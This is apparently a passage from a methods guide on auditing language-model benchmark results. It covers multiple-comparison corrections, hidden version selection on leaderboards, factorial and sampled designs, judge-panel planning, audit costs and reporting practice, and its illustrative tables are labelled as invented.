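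It is a common mistake to conclude that the prompt matters because A's lead is significant under only one prompt. A 4-point lead might be just significant under one prompt and a 3-point lead just short of significance under the other, though the two leads barely differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman made the general point in a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better in some patients than in others. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial, recommends testing the difference between the effects directly. It warns that these tests often have too little data to detect a real difference, so some researchers accept a 10% significance threshold instead of 5%, provided they agree on it in advance.

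An audit with 20 alternative settings involves 20 such tests, and at a 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction, which Neuhof and Benjamini use to compare models, guards against this by comparing the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### Leaderboards and hidden selection

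Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 claims that one model beats the model ranked next to it on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They divided each lead by its standard error, using paired results. A lead had to be about 1.64 standard errors to pass their test, but the median was 0.17, and only three claims passed. For the other 391 pairs, the data could not establish which model was better, though the models are not necessarily tied. The leaderboard listed nearly 400 models, so neighbours were often very close.

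A developer can also test several versions of a model privately and submit only the best. The submitted score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the span grows with the number of settings. Yang and Chen cite a documented case of Meta testing 27 versions of Llama 4 on a different leaderboard before a release. Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing.

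The answer depends on how alike the versions are. If their scores rise and fall together when the test items change, 27 versions give luck few extra chances. If the scores vary independently, luck has nearly 27 separate chances. Yang and Chen therefore draw a sensitivity curve for each claim, as follows:

1. Assume a minimum correlation between the scores of any two hidden versions.
2. Suppose that every hidden version is exactly as good as the competitor, the case in which luck is most likely to produce a false lead.
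3. Calculate the probability that the best of *k* versions would lead by at least the published margin.
4. Find the largest *k* for which this probability is no more than 5%.
5. Repeat for other correlations, and plot the largest *k* against the correlation.

The leaderboard's top claim rested on a lead of 2.61 standard errors, which a single version would reach by chance about 0.45% of the time. With no assumption about correlation, the lead remains significant at the 5% level for up to 11 versions, because 11 × 0.45% is about 5%. It remains significant for 13 to 17 versions if the correlation is at least 0.42 to 0.56, values that Yang and Chen based on public model families. For 27 versions, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the leaderboard's second version remained significant with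 27 hidden versions under every correction they tried.

The curve does not estimate how many versions a developer tested, and nobody outside the developer can measure the correlation between them. Even when the correlation can be measured, it depends on how the researcher resamples the test. In a family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the typical correlation was 0.46 when they resampled individual items and 0.92 for whole MMLU subjects. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of versions in advance, so it does not cover a developer who keeps creating new versions in response to benchmark results.

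Evaluators create the same bias when they try many settings and publish the best score. With 1.5 points of noise and 25 settings that make no real difference, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Rerunning the chosen setting and reporting only the new result removes the bias from run-to-run noise, but only new items can remove any advantage that came from the original selection of items.

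## Weighing the cost of an audit against what it shows

Trying another setting may take a few seconds of computing or weeks of training, depending on what the auditor has to repeat.

| What to repeat | Typical reasons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the metric | New tolerance, penalty or rule for missing answers | Almost nothing |
| Grade again | New judge model, corrected test program | One judgement or test per stored answer |
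| Run the model again | New prompt, time limit or token budget | A full set of model calls, plus grading |
| Train again | New training budget or learning rate | A new model, plus running and grading it |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because asking nine judges to grade every answer three times can cost more than running a small model once.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers follow a similar order. A change to the first number, as in the move from 3.0 to 4.0, means that users have to rerun their models because the tasks, prompts or resources are different. A change to the second lets users regrade old answers, for example with a corrected checker. A change to the third affects only details such as documentation, so users can reuse old scores. The scheme is cautious, requiring a rerun even if the maintainers only remove tasks, although anyone with a result for each task could recompute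 the score from the remaining ones. It has no level for retraining because the benchmark tests finished models.

One rerun can be very expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its run for the version 4.0 leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Testing both under one more prompt would take about 28 billion more tokens if they wrote as much as before. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports using 2.5 billion tokens and about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight benchmarks from that leaderboard costs a median of about $800, though a leading model can cost up to $2,829 on a single benchmark.

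An audit can have many more settings than runs. The earlier worked example with two judges had 16 settings, but each system needed only eight runs because both judges could grade the same answers. Testing five tolerances in each setting would multiply the number of settings by five without adding any runs. An auditor should therefore try every reasonable option that needs only recomputing, and be selective only about options that need new runs.

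### Choosing which combinations to run

The number of reruns grows quickly when an auditor combines several choices. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (Gu, Jun and Althoff, 2023) gives the example of five choices with four options each, which produce 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A full factorial design tests them all. If each needed a new run at $800, testing one agent would cost about $819,000.

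Changing one parameter at a time is far cheaper. The auditor runs the reference setting and the three alternatives for each of the five parameters, for a total of 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 runs, or $12,800. But this design never tests two changes together, so it misses interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether system A beats system B under every reasonable setting. The reference setting uses low reasoning effort and no worked examples in the prompt.

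| Worked examples | Reasoning effort | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Five | Low | 72% | 69% | 3 points |
| None | High | 76% | 73% | 3 points |
| Five | High | 78% | 80% | −2 points |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

One-at-a-time testing covers the first three rows, where A leads by at least 3 points. Each change alone reduces A's lead by one point, so the auditor would expect A to lead by 2 points with both changes. Instead, B wins by 2, perhaps because it learns from the examples only when it has room to reason. The interaction is A's actual lead minus its expected lead, or −4 points. With only two parameters, the auditor could have found it with one more run.

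Testing one change at a time can also make a change look more important than it usually is. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with five published improvements switched on or off. One of them, a gate that filters the output of the model's attention layers, reduced the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model, several times the variation between repeated runs. On average across 16 combinations of the improvements, however, the gate increased the loss by 0.0018, which is small enough to be due to chance.

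Sengupta used a fractional factorial design, which runs a balanced part of the full grid. Five on-off switches have 32 combinations. Sengupta coded each switch as +1 when on and −1 when off, then ran the 16 combinations whose codes multiply to +1. Each switch is on in half of these runs and off in the other half, so every run contributes to the estimate of every switch's effect.

Running fewer combinations causes aliasing, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In Sengupta's 16 runs, the gate's code always equals the product of the other four switches' codes, so the estimated effect of the gate includes any interaction among those four. Likewise, the estimated interaction between any two switches includes the interaction among the other three. Sengupta repeated the runs with a second random seed, which reduces chance variation but doesn't remove the aliasing.

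Statisticians grade these designs by resolution. Sengupta's has resolution V, which keeps the effects of single switches and pairs separate. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a smaller design of resolution IV, with 8 of the 16 combinations of four components. This design separates single effects from interactions between pairs, but can't separate all the pair interactions from one another. It suits an auditor who mainly wants to know which parameters matter, but an auditor who suspects a particular interaction needs a higher resolution or a few extra runs to test it.

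A balanced design can test five parameters with four options each in 16 runs, the same number as one-at-a-time testing. Every option appears in four runs, and every pair of options from different parameters appears together exactly once. Averaging the four runs for an option gives a less noisy result than a single run. However, interactions between pairs of parameters can distort the estimates for single parameters. An unexpected result in one run is a reason to test that combination further.

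### Random samples of the grid

An auditor can also choose combinations at random. This gives up some balance but supports a simple statement about the whole grid. If 5% of the settings reverse a conclusion, a random sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. If none of the 16 reverses it, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of the settings in the grid would. (This assumes that chance variation is small enough for each run to show which system is ahead.)

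Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, compared three ways of sampling a grid to find which choices affect the results most. Uniform sampling gives every combination the same chance of being drawn. Round robin goes through the options in turn and draws a random untested combination containing each, so that rare options are not left out. Sketching favours combinations with the most influence on a simple model in which each choice adds a fixed amount to the result.

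The methods needed about 20% of the grid on average to rank the important choices correctly. On a real multiverse analysis with 2,977 combinations, round robin needed 9.7%, sketching 10.4% and uniform sampling 16.2%. Round robin's advantage over uniform sampling was larger on an artificial grid in which one choice had 50 options (18% compared with 48%). But neither round robin nor sketching beat uniform sampling on a grid with a strong interaction. Sketching assumed that choices did not interact, and adding interactions to its model helped only slightly.

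Even 10% of 1,024 combinations is more than 100 runs, which few auditors could afford with a modern agent. Sampling is therefore more useful for regrading, or for cheap models. If the auditor only wants to check that the software works, far fewer runs will do. Gu and colleagues built a tool that picks a small set of combinations in which every option appears at least once. It cut the number of runs by more than 98% in seven multiverse analyses. It can miss faults that only a particular combination causes, though the researchers consider those rare. Four runs could cover every option in the grid of 1,024, so this is a sensible test to run before paying for a larger audit.

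### Stopping before the end

Liu and colleagues built a display that updates the estimates and their confidence intervals as results arrive, so an analyst can stop when the results are precise enough or when something looks broken. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant is riskier. If two systems don't really differ, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but testing at five equally spaced points as the data accumulate gives at least one about 14% of the time. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each point. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical tasks, describes a sequential method called AnyRank that ranks robot control programs with up to 50% fewer trials than other rigorous methods.

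Other methods save money within a run. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a program that predicts from an agent's early steps whether its attempt will succeed, and stops the attempt once the prediction is confident enough. The researchers tested the program on agents that were not in its training data. An audit would also need evidence that the program works under settings that were not in that data, because a new time limit or set of tools may change which early steps predict success.

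An evaluator can also stop after part of the task list. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run may save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks. Running the tasks in a random order, with every group represented from the start, reduces this risk.

### Using a pilot study to plan the spending

A small pilot study can show where to spend an audit's budget. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a pilot that crosses the factors likely to matter, such as items, prompts and judges. The auditor estimates how much each factor contributes to the variance of the scores, then uses these estimates to predict the precision of larger designs before running them.

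Messing tried this on 141 answers from four models on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt contributed less than 0.5% on its own, although its effect varied between judges. The obvious step is to use more judges.

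| Design for 141 answers | Relative cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 judge, 1 run | 1 | Starting point |
| 3 prompts, 3 judges, 1 run | 9 | 49% lower |
| 5 prompts, 3 judges, 8 runs | 120 | Only a further 5% lower |

In the most expensive design, most of the budget goes to asking the same judges the same questions again, even though their answers already varied little between repeats.

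On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored without a judge, the same method led to a different recommendation. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing compared three ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls across a pool of 200 questions. The planned allocation added more questions first and turned to new prompt wordings after using them all. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Asking as many different questions as possible with one prompt worked well until the questions ran out, after which extra calls brought no further improvement. At large budgets, the planned allocation had roughly half the error of this third approach.

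That halving depends on the limit of 200 questions. MMLU has more than 14,000, and an evaluator with access to all of them could have kept benefiting from new questions for much longer. The method is more valuable for benchmarks that can't easily grow, such as those with hand-built tasks.

A pilot that includes a faulty setting can also misdirect an audit's budget. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for MMLU but forgot to ask for a letter in it, so the harness cut off many answers. Messing left that prompt out, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. If Messing had kept it and counted the cut-off answers as wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70%, and the plan would have called for many more of them.

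### When more judges are worth more than more items

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the same kind of planning to benchmarks in which judge models give each answer a score. The calculation assumes a paired comparison, with the same items and judges for both systems, so the general difficulty of the items and strictness of the judges cancel out. Four sources of error remain:

- *σ*²_si, because some items suit one system better than another
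- *σ*²_sj, because some judges favour one system over another
- *σ*²_sij, because a judge may favour a system on a particular item
- *σ*²_e, because a judge may give a different score when asked again.

With *n*_i items, *n*_j judges and *n*_r repeated judgements, the error variance of each system's score is

*σ*²_δ = *σ*²_si / *n*_i + *σ*²_sj / *n*_j + *σ*²_sij / (*n*_i *n*_j) + *σ*²_e / (*n*_i *n*_j *n*_r).

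The minimum detectable difference is then about 1.96 × √(2*σ*²_δ). The measured difference between two systems has to be at least this large to be significant at the 5% level. If their true difference is exactly this large, the test will detect it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times as large.

Adding items reduces every term except *σ*²_sj / *n*_j, which falls only when the evaluator adds judges. Suppose each judge scores every answer once on a scale from 0 to 5, and the four variances are 0.30, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.10.

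| Source of error | 1 judge, 5,000 items | 4 judges, 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| System and item | 0.00006 | 0.00060 |
| System and judge | 0.04000 | 0.01000 |
| System, item and judge | 0.00006 | 0.00015 |
| Repeated judgements | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 0.04014 | 0.01080 |
| **Minimum detectable difference** | **0.56** | **0.29** |
| Judgements per system | 5,000 | 2,000 |

*Invented values, for illustration only.*

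Four judges can detect a difference about half as large as a single judge can, with 40% of the judgements. Even with an unlimited number of items, the smallest difference the single judge could detect would be 0.55.

This argument applies only to claims that go beyond the chosen judge. If a paper claims that A beats B according to one named judge, that judge's preferences are part of what the paper measures. Averaging across judges makes sense only if an auditor would accept them as alternatives to one another, and it can't remove a bias they all share. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so averaging four judges from one developer is less useful than averaging four from different developers.

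Anand estimated the variances from about 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of items, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. The fairest comparison is on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, where the minimum detectable difference was 0.54 points and all 17 published improvements were smaller.

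Those minimums are probably too high for a careful evaluation, because Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel when interpreting the results. The next table compares the two panels by reliability, the share of the variation in systems' scores that reflects real differences between the systems. Researchers often aim for a reliability of 0.8.

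| Items from | Best possible with one judge: six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Best possible with one judge: all nine | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's own set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

*The best possible values assume unlimited items. The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three judgements of each answer.*

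Better scoring instructions can save money by reducing the need for a larger panel. Anand had used the same general instructions for all four sets of items. In a comparison using eight of the judges, replacing those instructions with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

When judges were asked which of two answers was better, their disagreements about systems almost disappeared, and a single judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Even then, one judge with 500 items could detect only differences in win rate of about 10 points or more. These figures are less precise because this part of the study included only 11 systems.

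Under Anand's model, repeated judgements are a poor use of a fixed budget because they reduce only the last term of the formula, while a new item or judge also reduces other terms. For MT-Bench, the best design was 30 items and four judges with a budget of 120 judgements per system, and 108 items and ten judges with a budget of 1,080. In both designs, each judge graded each answer once. This calculation counts only the cost of judging. If an agent's answers are expensive to produce, it makes sense to have more judges grade fewer answers.

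The pilot still needs repeats, because the auditor can't estimate *σ*²_e without them. The auditor should also check that the judges actually run again on each repeat. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed requests had saved earlier responses and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### How many items a ranking needs

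The number of items needed also depends on how much of the ranking matters. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested five small open-weight models on reworded questions from GSM8K (school word problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They repeatedly drew random samples from the 200 questions used for each benchmark and compared each sample's ranking of the models with the ranking on all 200.

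| Questions | GSM8K: pairs in the same order | GSM8K: same full ranking | ARC: pairs in the same order | ARC: same full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 39% | 78% | 15% |
| 50 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 25% |
| 100 | 97% | 62% | 94% | 49% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 97% | 67% |

With 100 GSM8K questions, 97% of model pairs were in the right order, but the full ranking matched only 62% of the time. Five models form ten pairs, and one misordered pair makes the full ranking wrong. The errors probably occurred because two models differed by only one percentage point. An auditor who wants to know whether a strong model beats a weak one can use a small sample, but ranking every model correctly may take more questions than the benchmark has.

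These percentages are somewhat inflated. The "full" audit covered only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so a sample of 100 contains half of the questions it is compared with. Agreement with a ranking on the whole benchmark would probably be lower.

*CleanScore* also shows how an audit's budget can go to the wrong part. The paper's audit mainly tests whether models do better on the published wording of a question than on new wordings, which might mean that they saw the question in training. Because a reworded question may simply be harder, Opoku and Banahene compare this gap with the gap on unpublished control questions. In simulations of a larger audit with 800 benchmark questions, they planted a 10-point advantage for the published wording. With 300 control questions, the simulated audit detected the advantage less than 1% of the time for three of the five models. With 900, it did so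 at least 95% of the time for all five. The researchers therefore knew before running any models that buying more benchmark questions would not solve the problem.

### Whether thorough audits favour rich groups

Researchers disagree about whether more elaborate evaluations help or harm reproducibility. An audit with many settings gives readers more information about a result, but fewer groups can afford to repeat the audit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the total cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen steeply. It argues that such costs make testing unaffordable for independent and academic groups and have shifted the work to well-funded private firms. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent evaluation results, raises the same concern about the gap between rich and poor research groups.

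Publishing the outputs can reduce the cost of later audits. *Messier* spent about $10,000 on evaluations and released the results so that others would not have to repeat them, and Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their agent runs. A group with almost no budget can then rescore the answers, and one with a small budget can try a new judge. Logs can also reveal faults that don't show in the scores. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that benchmark data had leaked into one of their agent programs, and they discarded its results.

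Stored outputs are sometimes the only way to check a result. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model with another version under the same name without notice, so even a well-funded group may be unable to repeat a run exactly. However, auditors still have to run a model again to test a new prompt.

A large audit can include a small core that is practical for other groups to rerun. Suppose the full audit covers 2,000 items under 16 settings, which takes 32,000 answers per system. A core of 200 items under the three most influential settings takes 600, less than 2% as many. If the original answers are public, a second group can compare its results with them item by item. It could confirm a large effect of the prompt, but probably not the order of two closely matched systems.

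On balance, the cost of large audits is a good reason to release outputs but a weak reason to test fewer settings. A paper that tests only one setting is cheaper to repeat, but repeating it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on that setting. Messing's projections also suggest that thoroughness need not be so expensive, since a design costing 9 times as much as the simplest one gained most of what one costing 120 times as much would have.

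### Deciding when to stop

An auditor should run another setting only if a plausible result would change the conclusion. The range of plausible results can come from the pilot, published results or a calculated limit, such as the score a system would get if all its missing answers were right. The run also has to be precise enough to detect the change. If a 2-point change would matter but the minimum detectable difference is 5 points, the auditor should either increase the precision or leave the setting untested and report that.

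Suppose system A leads system B by 5 points, and the claim is that A leads under every reasonable setting. Based on a pilot, the auditor expects that a different prompt could reduce the lead by up to 4 points, a different judge by up to 3 and a larger memory allowance by up to 0.5. (These are invented figures.) No single change could reverse the order, but the prompt and the judge together could. The auditor therefore tests that combination next, and what happens then depends on the result:

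- If A still leads by 2 points, more memory could not plausibly reverse the order, and the auditor can stop.
- If A leads by 0.3 points, more memory could reverse it, so that setting is worth running, provided the auditor can measure such a small lead.
- If A trails by 3 points, well beyond chance variation, the claim is false and no further setting can rescue it. The auditor would continue only to find out how widely the reversal applies.

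Testing the least favourable combination of settings early often shows with few runs whether a result holds, although an unexpected interaction could make another combination worse. Also testing a few randomly chosen settings reduces this risk somewhat.

The rule lets the auditor cheat by dismissing any inconvenient setting as unlikely to matter. Writing down the expected ranges before the main runs, with the evidence for them, makes this harder. When there is no evidence about a parameter, the auditor can test it on a small sample of items before deciding. The decision also depends on the stakes. A 1% chance of overturning a result may not justify a rerun for an ordinary leaderboard, but it may for a test of whether a model is safe to release.

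## Reporting an audit so that others can use it

A reader who rejects one of the auditor's choices should still be able to use the rest of the audit. This is possible only if the report includes the results behind its summary and enough detail to interpret them.

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Conclusion tested | The exact claim, and how large a change would matter |
| Reference setting | The value of every parameter, including software defaults, and the reason for choosing this setting |
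| Settings run | All of them, including any the auditor discarded, and reasonable ones left untested |
| Results | Each system's score in each setting, with the number of items and of unreadable answers |
| Chance variation | The number of repeats, and intervals for the differences between systems |
| Rank reversals | Which pairs change order, in which settings, and whether by more than chance |
| Total cost | Tokens, money and time for the whole audit, including discarded runs |
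| Stored outputs | Every answer and every judge's verdict, matched to its item and setting |

Auditors can easily forget to explain why they chose the reference setting. The reason matters because a score from a public leaderboard's default setting means something different from a score in the setting where the developer's own model did best. When evaluators adjust a test as they go, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging or development run for a final one.

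A model's name alone does not identify what the evaluator ran, because companies sometimes change a model without renaming it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) therefore ask for the date of each run. The version label of the packaged software environment in which an agent works can also later point to different contents, but a digest, a code computed from the contents, changes whenever they do. The researchers provide a template for recording these details, and small additions to two agent programs that fill it in after each run. An auditor could publish one such record per setting.

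Stored outputs are useful for more than rescoring. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark on which the full records showed that wrong charges and refunds were the agents' most common rule violations. But publishing outputs can expose the test questions to future models' training. In that case, an auditor can instead give other researchers access on request. Reuel and colleagues similarly give full marks for controlled access to test data when they score benchmarks.

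### A compact report

Suppose an auditor compares two coding agents on 400 tasks. The core of the report could be this short:

> We tested the claim that system A solves more tasks than system B under each of three published prompts, with a limit of either 10 or 30 minutes per task. The reference setting used the benchmark's defaults, prompt 1 and 10 minutes. We ran each system four times per task in each setting, for a total of 19,200 attempts, and discarded none. We did not test other agent programs. The audit cost $6,000, including $800 for the reference setting. All attempts, test results and run records are public.

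| Setting | System A | System B | A's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, 10 minutes (reference) | 62.0% | 56.0% | 6.0 points (3.0 to 9.0) |
| Prompt 2, 10 minutes | 60.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 points (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Prompt 3, 10 minutes | 61.5% | 56.0% | 5.5 points (2.5 to 8.5) |
| Prompt 1, 30 minutes | 68.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 points (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Prompt 2, 30 minutes | 66.5% | 63.0% | 3.5 points (0.5 to 6.5) |
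| Prompt 3, 30 minutes | 63.0% | 64.0% | −1.0 points (−4.0 to 2.0) |

*Invented figures, for illustration only. The intervals allow for both the choice of tasks and variation between runs.*

The report should also include a test of whether the lead changes. Suppose the longer limit reduces A's lead by 6.5 points under Prompt 3, with an interval of 3.1 to 9.9, and by 2.0 and 1.5 points under the other two prompts, with intervals that both include zero.

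The strongest claim these data support is "With a 10-minute limit, A solves more tasks of this kind than B under all three prompts, by an estimated 5 to 6 points. With a 30-minute limit, A leads under Prompts 1 and 2, but we found no lead under Prompt 3."

The results do not support the claim the auditor set out to test, that A beats B whatever the prompt and time limit. They also don't show that B is better under Prompt 3 with 30 minutes, because the interval there includes a 2-point lead for A. The table's one rank reversal could be due to chance, but the fall in A's lead probably isn't.

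### What each summary shows and hides

A paper can report results for six settings in a table, but results for 600 have to be summarized. Even a short table has to be summarized for the abstract, and each common summary leaves something out.

| Summary | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | Every result, so readers can drop settings they reject | Patterns, once there are many rows |
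| Range | The most extreme results | Which settings produced them, and how typical they are |
| Curve | How results change with one numerical parameter, and where systems cross | The effect of every parameter held fixed |
| Specification curve | All the results in order, with the choices behind each | Chance variation, unless the auditor adds intervals |
| Share of settings that preserve a ranking | How often a conclusion holds within the grid | The size of the lead, and which choice reverses it |
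| Importance of each choice | Which parameters move the result most | Whether they move it far enough to change the conclusion |

When a report compares two systems, the range of the difference between their scores is more useful than a separate range for each, because it compares them under the same conditions. In the example, A scores between 60% and 68%, and B between 55% and 64%. These ranges overlap mostly because both systems do better with more time, but readers can misread the overlap as a sign that the two often change rank. A's lead under the same conditions ranges from −1 to 6 points.

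A specification curve sorts the results by size and plots them above a chart of the choices that produced each one. For the example, it would look roughly like this:

| A's lead | −1.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | | | ● | | | ● |
| Prompt 2 | | ● | | ● | | |
| Prompt 3 | ● | | | | ● | |
| 10 minutes | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| 30 minutes | ● | ● | ● | | | |

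The three smallest leads all come from the 30-minute limit, a pattern that is harder to spot in an unsorted list. The marks for Prompt 3 are far apart, which may mean that its effect depends on the time limit. The smooth rise from left to right comes from the sorting and would appear even if the numbers were pure noise.

A keeps its lead in five of the six settings, or 83%. That figure is the share of settings in this grid, not the probability that A will win in practice. If the auditor added three more prompts that behaved like Prompt 1, A would lead in 11 of 12 settings, or 92%, even though the systems had not changed.

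### Measuring which choice mattered

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose a framework called DECIDE for ranking choices by their influence. It compares settings that differ in only one choice. To find the total effect of the time limit in the example, the auditor would:

1. Fix the prompt and calculate the variance of A's lead across the two time limits.
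2. Repeat this for each of the other prompts.
3. Average the three variances.

The variance of two numbers is the square of half their difference. The time limit changes A's lead by 2.0, 1.5 and 6.5 points under the three prompts, so the variances are 1.00, 0.56 and 10.56, and the total effect is their mean, 4.04.

Reversing the order of the steps gives the main effect, the part that remains after averaging over the other choices. A's average lead is 5.5 points at 10 minutes and 2.17 at 30, a difference of 3.33, so the main effect is 2.78. The rest of the total effect comes from interactions with the prompt.

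| Choice | Total effect | Main effect | Main as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 4.04 | 2.78 | 69% |
| Prompt | 2.61 | 1.35 | 52% |

*In squared percentage points, calculated from the invented report.*

The overall variance of the six leads is 5.39. The two total effects add up to more than that because both include the interaction between prompt and time limit. Because DECIDE uses averages and variances here, dividing its results by the overall variance gives the Sobol' indices, which are standard in sensitivity analysis.

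A common alternative is to fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, then compare the coefficients. Rewolinski and colleagues built a small example in which this fails. Changing either of the first two choices always moves a system's accuracy by 5 points, but the direction depends on the other choice in the pair. Changing a third choice moves accuracy by 4 points, always in the same direction. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two choices no importance and ranks the third highest, while DECIDE's total effect ranks the first two higher. An analyst who suspected the interaction could add it to the regression, but with many choices it is hard to know which interactions to include.

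The difference also appears in real data. In a set of 1,728 analyses of whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier, one choice was whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale. This choice ranked third of seven by total effect but last by main effect, which made up only 0.1% of the total. An analyst who looked only at main effects would have dismissed it. The methods sometimes agree, though. On one of the fertility studies that Steegen and colleagues reanalysed, DECIDE and regression both ranked the definition of relationship status first.

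Averages can also hide a large but rare effect. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated 12 choices with 4,096 combinations. One choice cut accuracy by 30 points, but only in the 32 combinations where six others had particular values. It ranked last by average variance but first by the largest change each choice could cause. The largest change is more relevant to a safety test, where one bad setting may be enough to cause harm.

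Benchmark auditors need to account for chance more carefully than these examples suggest. Rewolinski and colleagues tested DECIDE on social-science analyses, which they treat as giving the same result every time, but a language model's score varies between runs. This noise inflates every importance score. If the noise in each result has variance *σ*², then noise alone gives a choice with *k* options an average total effect of *σ*²(*k* − 1)/*k*. In the invented report, the intervals for the changes in A's lead imply a *σ*² of about 1.5. Noise would therefore add about 0.75 to the time limit's total effect and 1.0 to the prompt's, which is more than a third of the prompt's score.

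DECIDE also needs results for all or nearly all settings. An auditor who ran only 16 settings from a grid of 1,024 would have few groups of settings that differed in only one choice. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest estimating the scores from a carefully chosen subset, but leave the method for future work.

### When one number is enough

A single headline number is justified when the setting is already fixed. A company that will run its agent with Prompt 1 and a 10-minute limit can use A's 6-point lead in that setting and ignore the other five settings. The number still needs an interval and a description of the setting, because the company may later change its prompt.

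A weighted average can also be useful if users work in several settings and the evaluator knows how often each occurs. Suppose everyone uses Prompt 1, with 80% of tasks at the 10-minute limit and 20% at the 30-minute limit. A's expected lead is then 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 5.6 points. The plain average over all six settings, 3.8 points, would describe only users who divided their tasks equally among the six.

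Maintainers of a leaderboard that tracks progress over several years also have good reason to keep one setting, since changing it would break the comparison with older models. But they should occasionally check whether the setting favours some new models over others. Reporting a single number is rarely justified for safety tests, because an attacker can choose the prompt and the budget.

### What benchmark papers disclose

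Benchmark papers often omit details of even the one setting they used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and four older single-answer benchmarks (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP). They also checked the projects' public code pages. They scored each paper in up to five categories, giving 0 for absent disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full.

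| Category | Mean for eight agent benchmarks | Mean for four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, items used and scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent program, tools, limits and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

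None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the models. AgentBench came closest by giving an approximate number of model calls, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi decided this was not enough for partial credit. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from picking the best of many attempts.

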